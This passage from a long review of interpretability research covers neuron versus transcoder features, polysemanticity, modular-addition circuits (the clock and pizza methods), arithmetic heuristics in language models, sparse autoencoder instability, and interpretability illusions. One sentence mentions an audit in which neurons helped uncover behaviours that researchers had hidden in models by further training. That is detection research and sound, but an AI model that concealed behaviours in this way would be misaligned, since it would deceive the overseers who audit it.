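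Shabalin and Piotrowski compared learned features with neurons in 13 open-source transcoders for models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines what activates it, and a decoder direction, which determines what it adds. They called a feature a "neuron feature" if both directions were close to the corresponding directions of a single neuron. In late layers, neuron features were a minority of the learned features but accounted for around half of all feature activations, and for more than 80% in the largest Gemma model. They were much rarer in early layers.

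Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained transcoders on the same layer from different random starts. With a dictionary of about 32,000 features, 94% of the neuron features had a close match in another run, compared with about 9% of the rest. With about a million features, the figures were 91% and 1%. They conclude that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the layer. As a claim about which features recur across runs, this is a little too strong, because about 11,500 other features in the largest dictionary also had a close match, slightly more than the number of neuron features that did.

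Another test compared how the layer and the transcoder respond to small changes in their input. The Jacobian of a layer is a table of slopes,

J_ij = ∂y_i / ∂x_j,

where each entry gives the rate at which output number i changes with input number j. Two networks can produce similar outputs and still have different slopes, in which case they compute those outputs differently. The transcoders' slopes matched the layer's mainly where neuron features were responsible. The other features helped to reproduce the layer's output without following its computation.

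In a simpler comparison, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only a layer's strongest neuron activations at each token. This worked badly until they trained a linear correction for the layer's output. With the correction, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than when a transcoder replaced the layer, even though the transcoder explained more of the variance in the layer's output. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore has little effect on the model's predictions.

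Recurrence has a narrower meaning here than in the retraining test for content. Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained the transcoder, not the language model, so their result shows that the same structure recurs when transcoders are retrained on one network. A newly trained language model might still distribute computation among its neurons differently.

### What single neurons miss

Neurons and transcoder features were about equally consistent when Shabalin and Piotrowski tested only the strongest activations. When they sampled from the whole range, neurons were noticeably less consistent. The neurons' weaker activations fell into several coherent clusters, the pattern expected of polysemantic neurons.

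Neurons also failed to single out two-word phrases. For each of 1,500 phrases from web text, Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the unit that best predicted the phrase, then looked at the text that activated this unit most. In that text, transcoder features fired on the phrase in 75.6% of cases, while neurons in dense models, which use all their neurons on every token, almost never did. Neurons in Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, did so in 20.1% of cases. The dense neurons had still scored 0.988 out of 1 on a standard measure of how well they separated text with the phrase from text without it, so a neuron can help to detect a phrase without standing for it.

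Neurons with broad meanings could together pick out a particular phrase, much as "red" and "circle" together pick out red circles. Each neuron could then be readable even if many finer distinctions exist only as combinations of neurons. Facts seem to work similarly. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally stood for related concepts.

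The number of neurons in use is another obstacle. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the pruning test of Tigges and colleagues to 23 open models, 17 of them dense. It counted the neurons each model had to keep to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. As the Gemma 3 models grew, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold.

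| Dense model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These counts measure how many neurons are involved, not how many functions each one has. Even if all 286,000 neurons were interpretable, nobody could follow them all for every token.

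In the reply, inneratom-ai also questions how Tigges and colleagues counted neurons. They had left an extra expert that processes every token untouched. When inneratom-ai included it, the same rule kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%.

An expert's neurons may also look selective only because the router sends them similar tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's sorting with a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective as before, so much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens. This may not apply to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is, but inneratom-ai had not yet checked. Cammarata reports similar results for dense and mixture-of-experts models. If other researchers confirm this,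 the concern about the router would matter less.

### Compression between the neurons

Readable neurons do not rule out superposition elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream but not in the neurons, at least in well-trained models with no spare capacity. The stream needs compression more than the neurons do. In Llama 3.1 8B, all 459,000 neurons write to a stream of 4,096 dimensions, so their output directions have to overlap.

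Linsefors argues that if features overlapped in the neurons as well, the interference would create too much noise, and correcting it would probably not be worthwhile. She also cites a method that divides a network's weights into working components. It found fewer active components in the neuron layers than there are neurons. If the neurons stored extra features, it should have found more active components than neurons.

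Compression in the stream makes circuits hard to read even if every neuron has a clear label. Suppose neuron i adds its activation times v_i to the stream, and a later neuron j reads the stream with weights w_j. The direct connection between them has strength v_i · w_j. When thousands of directions share a small space, few of these products are exactly zero.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call connections that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour "interference weights". Two units that are never active on the same text can have a strong connection, which would mislead anyone who took it as part of how the model works. Turner and colleagues still describe neurons as polysemantic, but the problem would remain even if Cammarata were right about them.

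### From 1.7% to 90%

The two headline figures come from different models, count different units (neurons and poles) and use different standards of success, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of better tools. Running the new tools on GPT-2's neurons would help show how much of the difference is due to the tools. inneratom-ai announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure but had not published it by 28 November 2026.

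Single neurons provide clearer evidence. By looking at the Llama neuron's output, Shone and Dunlap found that it promotes "John", which the older description had missed. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic to which one tool had assigned several unrelated functions. The tool used only the preceding text, but the neuron was often detecting that the next word was "boat". Both neurons looked less coherent than they were because researchers had studied only what came before the activation.

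A failed attempt to label a part is therefore weak evidence that the part has no meaning, and equally weak evidence that it holds a concept beyond human understanding. The remaining 2% to 4% may shrink in the same way, but it is still a large number of poles. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, so if the audits are representative, roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles have no explanation.

### Readable neurons and explained behaviour

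Knowing what a neuron stands for does not explain what the model does with it. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports two sceptical reactions to the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University regards it as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure does not contradict Cammarata's, just as a person can know what most words in a book mean without following its argument.

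Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) measured part of this gap in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They used ten million prompts to find groups of up to 128 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that repeatedly work together, then tested the groups on ten million more. They counted a group as explaining what one or more layers contributed to a prediction if it passed two main tests. Removing the group had to change the prediction substantially, and keeping the group while removing nearly all the other neurons in those layers had to leave the prediction largely intact.

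One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes words that begin with a vowel more likely after "an". On average, the model's most likely next word had a probability of 0.57, and removing the six neurons changed that probability by 0.42. When Shilov and colleagues kept these six neurons, plus four that are nearly always important, and removed the other 86,006 in those layers, the probability changed by only 0.08.

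Removing any one of the six had almost no effect, because the other five compensate for its loss. The 37 airplane units in Freiesleben's example may also compensate for one another.

Shilov and colleagues found that small groups of neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer for 10.3% of the test prompts. They explained the contributions of at least 12 of the model's 32 layers for 3.3% of the prompts. The other prompts may depend on computations spread across many neurons, or the search may have missed the relevant groups.

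Neurons can be useful even when no one has fully explained them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they add, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models' behaviour with the neurons worked about as well as trained methods did, and the neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models by further training.

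testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks whether results like these extend beyond the text that researchers test. One of the original aims of interpretability was to explain and anticipate behaviour that surprises a model's own developers, and such behaviour may arise on inputs unlike any in the test set. A description that predicts a neuron's activations on ordinary web text could fail there.

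## Can an orderly computation look like noise?

Modular addition wraps around at a fixed number, just as three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons to add numbers from 0 to 112, wrapping at 113, so that 112 + 3 gives 2. After training on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, it answered the others almost perfectly.

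The network's method is hard to see in its weights. The network turns each number into a list of 128 values, and the lists for neighbours such as 40 and 41 look quite different. Nanda and colleagues found the order in these lists with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a series of values as a sum of waves. Only six waves contributed much to the lists. Later parts of the network used five of them, which complete 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 cycles over the 113 numbers. Waves this fast look irregular when plotted only at whole numbers. The fastest moves almost half a cycle from one number to the next, so its values jump between high and low.

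### Adding by rotation

Each wave has a cosine and a sine version, which together give a point on a circle. For frequency k, the number a is at the angle 2πka/p, where p is the number at which sums wrap. The network adds two numbers by adding their angles, and the sum wraps automatically because a full turn leads back to the same point. Beckmann and Queloz contrast this with a slide rule, which adds lengths along a straight line.

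A network has no built-in operation for adding angles, but it can get the same result by multiplying sines and cosines:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.

It then gives every candidate answer c a score. Leaving out the weight of each frequency, the score is

score(c) = the sum, over the frequencies k, of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. For the right answer, this happens at every frequency.

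Suppose p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4, so the right answer is 2. At frequency 1, each step around the circle is about 51.4 degrees. The number 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7. These angles add up to 462.9 degrees, or 102.9 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 2. The table gives the scores.

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
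| Frequency 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Total | 0.40 | −0.28 | 2 | −0.28 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −1.12 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer beats the best wrong answers, 1 and 3, by 0.38. Frequency 3 gives answers 1 and 3 very low scores, and adding it widens the lead to 1.60. Extra frequencies help more when p is larger. With 113 numbers, any single frequency gives the right answer a lead of only 0.0015, but the network's five frequencies, weighted equally, give it a lead of about 2.4.

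### Testing the formula

Nanda and colleagues fitted a weight to each of the five frequencies, and the formula then explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. When they replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the 5% that the formula missed had, on balance, been raising the loss.

They also found that removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse, while removing all frequencies except those five reduced it by 70%. The neurons affect the output mainly through ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five. Removing those directions raised the loss to 5.27, worse than guessing at random.

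Most of the neurons also made sense in the new coordinates. For 433 of the 512, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation. Replacing these neurons' activations with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%.

The network's test results also did not reveal the rotation method while it was forming. In its first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised the examples. Over the next 8,000 it built up the rotation method, but its answers to new pairs stayed poor. They improved only when the network lost what it had memorised.

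### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this method the clock and found that a small change in design produced a different method. They trained networks to add modulo 59. The clock needs products of sines and cosines, and one design removed an easy way to multiply by keeping the attention constant.

These networks instead averaged the two points on the circle. For frequency k, the midpoint between a and b is

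cos(πk(a − b)/p) × (cos(πk(a + b)/p), sin(πk(a + b)/p)).

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. The lines divide the disc like cuts across a pizza, and the network works out which line a midpoint is closest to. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs. The resulting score is

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The second factor is the clock's score, and the first shrinks it when a and b are far apart on the circle. In the example with p = 7 and frequency 1, the lead for 5 + 4 drops slightly, from 0.38 to 0.34. For 5 + 2, where the two points are nearly opposite, it drops to 0.08. Other circles make up for this, because numbers that are opposite on one circle can be close on another. A pizza network got 32.8% of its answers right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

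For each of those three circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the network's scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%. A researcher who had tried only the clock formula might have accepted it. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found that each formula explained 81% of the variance in artificial data generated by the other. It therefore measured how much more variance the formula explained when pizza terms were added to the clock terms. The increase was 19 percentage points for an artificial pizza network, but at most 0.12 percentage points for the real networks in that study.

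Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, deny that the two designs learn different algorithms. They trained hundreds of networks, grouped the neurons by frequency and studied each group as a whole. Before the nonlinear function, a typical first-layer neuron computed a wave in a plus a wave in b:

cos(2πka/p + φ) + cos(2πkb/p + φ′).

If the shifts φ and φ′ are equal, the group encodes the midpoint that the pizza method uses. The shifts were nearly equal in both designs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found the pizza's disc even in a clock network downloaded from Zhong and colleagues. They conclude that the clock method is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

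Part of this disagreement arises because the researchers examined different parts of the networks. Zhong and colleagues relied mainly on the outputs, which depended strongly on the distance between a and b in their pizza network and much less in their clock network. That difference is real, but it does not show that the clock network multiplies where the clock method requires it. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained a design whose activations barely depended on the distance, although its neurons encoded a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, rather than a disc or a clock.

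These networks also look more alike when described in less detail. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes them all as approximating the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. At that level, each circle narrows down the answer and the circles together determine it, whether the network uses the clock or the pizza algorithm.

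### Two accounts of shuffling

Researchers had a similar dispute about networks that combine shuffles. There are 120 ways to shuffle five items, and doing any two in a row has the same result as one of the 120. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the rotation explanation to this task, proposing that the network represents each shuffle as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices and compares the product with the matrix of every candidate answer.

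In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network and found almost no sign of matrix multiplication. They concluded that the neurons sort shuffles into sets called cosets, such as all the shuffles that put item 5 in first place. Each neuron adds a contribution from each of the two input shuffles, and these contributions cancel when the combined shuffle belongs to a particular set. With enough of these checks, the network can identify the combined shuffle. The network's scores resembled those of the matrix method, but they proved that counting shared sets would produce the same resemblance.

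They tested their account on 128 networks. Reversing the sign of both contributions left accuracy at 100%, as they expected, because the two still cancel. Reversing only one reduced accuracy to zero. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value reduced the loss, as the coset account predicts but the matrix account does not.

Even so, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) identified structure that both accounts had missed. The matrices rearrange a small set of points, just as rotating a tetrahedron onto itself rearranges its corners, and the neurons compare pairs of these points. This explains why the networks show signs of both matrices and cosets.

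Wu and colleagues turned explanations of a network into programs that guarantee a minimum accuracy without running the network on every input. If an explanation is right, its program can take shortcuts. The program based on their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks they tested, in about a third of the time needed to check every pair of inputs. The program based on the coset explanation gave no useful guarantee for any of the networks, although Wu and colleagues say they may have translated that explanation too strictly.

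Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account could not describe, and got results in the same direction as before. Interventions can rule out an explanation, but they give weaker evidence that one is complete. Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of their own networks, even though these have one hidden layer and perform a task that mathematicians understand fully.

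### Circles and helices in language models

Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, and they also arrange some concepts in circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models add numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number a by its size and by its position on four circles:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

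A line and a circle together make a helix, so this shape is called a generalised helix. A number's position on the circle with period 10 shows its last digit, and its position on the circle with period 2 shows whether it is odd or even. The number 37 is seven tenths of the way round the first circle and on the odd side of the second.

To test whether the models use this helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave the model GPT-J one sum and inserted a representation of a number from another. Inserting the real activations raised the score of the other sum's answer by 8.34 at the best layer. Inserting the fitted helix, which has only nine components, raised it by 7.21, and a standard statistical summary with nine components and no assumed shape raised it by 6.13. When the task was to multiply by 1.5, however, the summary raised the score more than the helix did (6.65 versus 5.16), so the helix probably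 leaves out something that the model uses for other tasks.

Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models add with the clock method. In GPT-J, attention moves the helices for a and b to the end of the prompt. Layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and later layers turn it into an answer. But the researchers could not isolate the computation that combines the two helices, the step that would distinguish the clock method from others.

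### A bag of rules of thumb

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that language models have no single algorithm for arithmetic and rely on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules. In Llama3-8B, one neuron activates on subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180. For 226 − 68, it slightly raises the score of 158. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number, and the small contributions together produce the right answer.

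Nikankin and colleagues needed about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, or 3,200 in all, to reproduce the model's performance on one operation. They matched 91% of these neurons to at least one rule. When they switched off all the neurons for a rule, accuracy on problems to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. It fell less on other problems. Accuracy did not fall to zero, partly because the model uses several rules for each problem.

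The two accounts overlap. A neuron that responds when the answer ends in 3 follows a simple rule, and its activation also repeats every 10 numbers, like one of the helix's circles. A rule about a range of answers could describe part of a wave with a longer period.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found neurons that fit both descriptions. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month is six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, even though it represents the months in a circle and could have moved six steps around it.

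They showed this by copying activations between questions. When they copied the internal sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied the sum from the month question into the arithmetic question, it answered 14. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but their copied sums produced different numbers, so the model had not yet wrapped the sum at 12. The researchers could not find a circle of months at the end of the prompt, where the sum was, in the layer that did the addition. The circle appeared there only several layers later. A neat shape in a model's activations may therefore have little to do with the computation it seems suited for.

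Just 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that layer, made most of the layer's contribution to computing sums. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off the rest of the layer instead left accuracy at 86%. The neurons formed groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the same neurons handled months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Two of them tracked whether the sum was odd or even, and without them the model tended towards wrong answers next to the correct one.

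These neurons may also help explain the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. In about 17 of the 28, one of the gated neuron's two readings varied with the starting month, weekday or hour and the other with the number to add, so multiplying the readings would combine the two. But for plain addition, both readings mixed the two numbers in all 28 neurons. Feucht and colleagues also do not know how the model turns a sum of 14 into February.

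Two other papers add evidence that language models use rules of thumb. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) found that neurons in three Llama models largely follow the same rules whether a problem is written in symbols, words or code. Nikankin and colleagues had looked for patterns in the neurons first and named them afterwards. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) instead defines several candidate explanations in advance, including the correct rule for comparing quantities, and measures which best predicts the model's answers and its responses to interventions. This makes the comparison fairer, although someone still has to think of the candidates.

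### Strange or merely long

A computation can be hard to understand because it uses a concept that people find strange, or because it has too many pieces to hold in mind, even if every piece is familiar. Teaching can help people understand a strange concept, but it helps much less when there are too many pieces. People then need notes, computers or a shorter description.

Few people would think of adding by rotating around five circles at once, as the modular addition network does, but the method is short, and anyone who knows some trigonometry can learn it and work an example by hand. The pizza method is a better example of strangeness because nobody had described it before Zhong and colleagues found it in a network, but a single paper was still enough for people to understand it. Understanding the shuffling networks takes more mathematics, all of which already existed.

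Nikankin and colleagues' account has the opposite problem. A rule like "the answer is between 150 and 180" is easy to understand, but 3,200 neurons are too many for a person to keep track of. Learning the neurons for one operation also isn't enough to understand the others, because roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation are unique to it.

The months example has both problems, because the waves are unfamiliar at first and the 28 neurons belong to only one layer of a longer process. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) warns that giving such a circuit a single name can make several interacting parts seem like one self-contained mechanism.

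A long explanation can also be a sign that a concept is missing. Before Nanda and colleagues' work, the obvious way to describe what their network does would have been a table of all 12,769 sums modulo 113. Each entry is ordinary arithmetic, but five frequencies replace nearly all of the table. Feucht and colleagues' grouping of 28 neurons by period suggests that some of the 3,200 arithmetic neurons may have a shorter description too.

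The 9% of neurons that matched none of Nikankin and colleagues' rules could be strange, mixed or noisy. Inspecting them by hand revealed no clear pattern. But the researchers had chosen the rules by looking for patterns that people can recognise, which they acknowledge limits what they could find. The same kind of inspection would have found no clear pattern in the modular addition network in its original coordinates.

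## Can interpretability tools find meaning that is not there?

Researchers can find a clear description for part of a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights and labelled the features automatically. For the largest model, the labels scored about as well as those for the trained version.

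### Features from untrained networks

Heap and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

- the trained model;
- the model at the start of training;
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random noise of the same mean and variance;
- the same randomised model, but with the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that encode tokens at the input;
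- a control, which kept the trained weights but received fresh noise instead of an embedding each time a token occurred, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

For each autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 randomly chosen features. It was then given passages with certain tokens marked, and used the description to judge whether those tokens activated the feature. The score is the probability of ranking a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised models overlapped, while the control scored near 0.5. Among the smallest Pythia models, trained models had a clearer lead over randomised ones, as in an earlier comparison of one-layer transformers by Bricken and colleagues.

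Heap and colleagues suggest that much of the structure comes from the text. A random network still gives each token its own embedding, so a word produces similar activations whenever it appears. Suppose z is a long list recording which words or other simple properties are present, with nearly every entry zero. If the columns of D are the directions for these properties, a layer receives x = Dz. Multiplying by random weights W gives

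Wx = (WD)z.

Because z stays the same when the directions change, an autoencoder can still recover it. In toy experiments, random networks with a nonlinearity sometimes made their inputs even easier to rebuild from a few features. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving structure or adding it matters more in transformers.

The average scores did not show a difference between the features of the randomised and trained models. Most features from the randomised models were simple. One responded to "papers" and another to "small". A third responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its label was "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, and some of these broader features still had accurate descriptions.

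The features of a random network carry real information, but the network does not use it to predict text. Heap and colleagues do not conclude that the features of trained models are meaningless. They recommend comparing every result with one from a randomised network, and measuring how abstract features are as well as how easy they are to label.

### Retraining the autoencoder

If an autoencoder finds the features that a network uses, training it again should produce the same list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed.

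Paulo and Belrose paired the features of the two dictionaries to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if both its encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Only 42% of the 32,768 features were shared. For dictionaries of about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When they trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35% of an autoencoder's features still appeared in none of the others.

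Unshared features had worse labels on average, but many were easy to understand. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.865 out of 1, although its similarity to the feature paired with it in the other dictionary was only 0.10.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The results depended on how the autoencoder limited the number of active features.

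| Type of autoencoder | Stable features | Unstable features | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the 64 strongest features per token | 52.2% | 9.8% | 0.892 |
| Penalises total feature strength (about 62 active per token) | 81.0% | 0.3% | 0.833 |

The penalty gave more consistent features but a worse reconstruction. Longer training helped the other type only up to a point, and about 8% of its features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

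However, unstable features are not just noise. As a group, they occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and these dimensions were much the same from run to run. Different runs can describe the same space using different directions, just as two surveyors can map one field using different pairs of axes. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 features unrestricted directions and placed the other 20 in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly every time, but directions in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. A feature that does not reappear may therefore be one of many possible directions within a real structure.

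Retraining also helped identify random networks when labels had not. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on an untrained GPT-2, few features were stable across retraining, even though many still had high-scoring labels. Learned features can be stable, since most transcoder features that match single neurons do recur.

### Changing the size of the dictionary

Researchers also have to choose how many features an autoencoder should learn. When it learns more, one feature often splits into several narrower ones. For example, a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, can split into separate features for letters, digits and base64 that encodes ordinary text.

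In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether this process reaches a natural end. They added features from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. A feature that improved the reconstruction contained something the smaller dictionary had missed, while one that made it worse mostly duplicated what was already there.

A dictionary of 1,536 features for GPT-2 had a feature for the phrase "make sure" that had no close counterpart in a dictionary of 768 features. The average reconstruction error was still falling at the largest size tested, from 1.21 with 49,152 features to 1.14 with 98,304. The absence of a feature from a small dictionary is therefore poor evidence that the network lacks it.

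Larger dictionaries also combined simpler features into single ones, as in the earlier "red circle" example. To test for this, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It divided a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini chose the correct feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

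Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and that researchers should choose a size to suit their task. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variation in the feature directions, so these parts may not fully account for "Einstein". The decomposition also doesn't show whether GPT-2 itself processes Einstein as one unit or several. Researchers would need interventions to find out.

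### Labels that change with the dataset

Researchers met a similar problem before sparse autoencoders became popular. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The neurons in this study are the 768 numbers that BERT's last layer uses to summarise a sentence.

On questions from Quora, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. On a set of Wikipedia passages, they described events on particular dates. On novels, they described people pulling out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone who had seen only one of these datasets could have labeled the neuron confidently, but two people who had seen different datasets would have disagreed about the label.

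To see how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set had been chosen. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 82% of the sets for random directions, compared with 14% of the sets of random sentences. Across four datasets, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

This happens partly because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to come from the same cluster and have something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the activation space, so changing the dataset changes which cluster is at the far end.

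Neuron 221 may still be meaningful, since the three kinds of sentence may have something in common, and random directions in a trained network can carry information too. But finding a pattern gave no reason to think the neurons were more meaningful than arbitrary directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues advise testing every label on several datasets.

### Good labels with little effect

A label can predict when a feature activates without showing what the feature does in the network. Joshi and colleagues note that a probe can accurately read a property from a direction even when changing that direction does not reliably change the model's behaviour.

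The unstable features in GPT-2 are a large-scale example. They had labels, often for capital letters, punctuation or word fragments. To test their effect, Gerasimov and colleagues replaced the residual stream at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and left out some of the features. Unstable features are active less often, so the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable ones to make the comparison fair. Removing the unstable features still raised the model's loss much less than removing the stable ones. Other parts of the model may have compensated, as with the six neurons that favour "an", but that is less likely when researchers remove many features together.

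In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, strengthening features in Llama 3.1 8B reproduced some of Anthropic's demonstrations, but the effects depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the change and the context. A feature that steers the model in one prompt may do little in another, so a few successful examples are weak evidence that its label is correct.

Interventions can also be hard to interpret. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues argued that replacing the part of an activation that lies along chosen directions could also create illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the earlier study's definition of an illusion would also rule out sensible explanations. They attributed the illusions in that study to its training and evaluation methods.

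### Matching any algorithm to any network

The same worry applies to explanations of whole computations. Suppose a network sees four objects and must decide whether the first pair and the second pair have the same relation, so that two matching pairs or two mismatched pairs count as "yes". A natural algorithm has three steps:

1. Check whether the first two objects match.
2. Check whether the last two match.
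3. Answer "yes" if the two results agree.

To test whether a network works this way, researchers look for the part of its activations that holds the result of step 1. For example, if the first pair in an input matches and the second does not, the answer is "no". Replacing the result of step 1 with "no match" from another input changes the algorithm's answer to "yes". Copying the corresponding part of the network's activations from that other input should change the network's answer too. The score is the percentage of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree.

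Finding the corresponding part requires a map. Researchers apply a reversible function φ to the activations h, swap some of the resulting numbers and then convert everything back:

h′ = φ⁻¹(swap(φ(h))).

The swap replaces neurons if φ changes nothing, and directions if φ is a rotation. But φ can also be a neural network, which allows far more complicated matches.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that with no limit on φ, a network that solves a task can be matched to any algorithm that solves it, under fairly mild conditions. The network must have enough room to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order. Each layer must give different inputs different activations, and each possible answer must be reachable from some activation of that layer. The possible inputs must also be countable, as finite texts are.

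The proof works because each activation then identifies its input, so the map can convert the activation into the value that the algorithm would have for that input. After a swap, the map can output an activation that makes the network produce the answer the algorithm would give. The map can therefore supply the algorithm's steps even if the network does not follow them.

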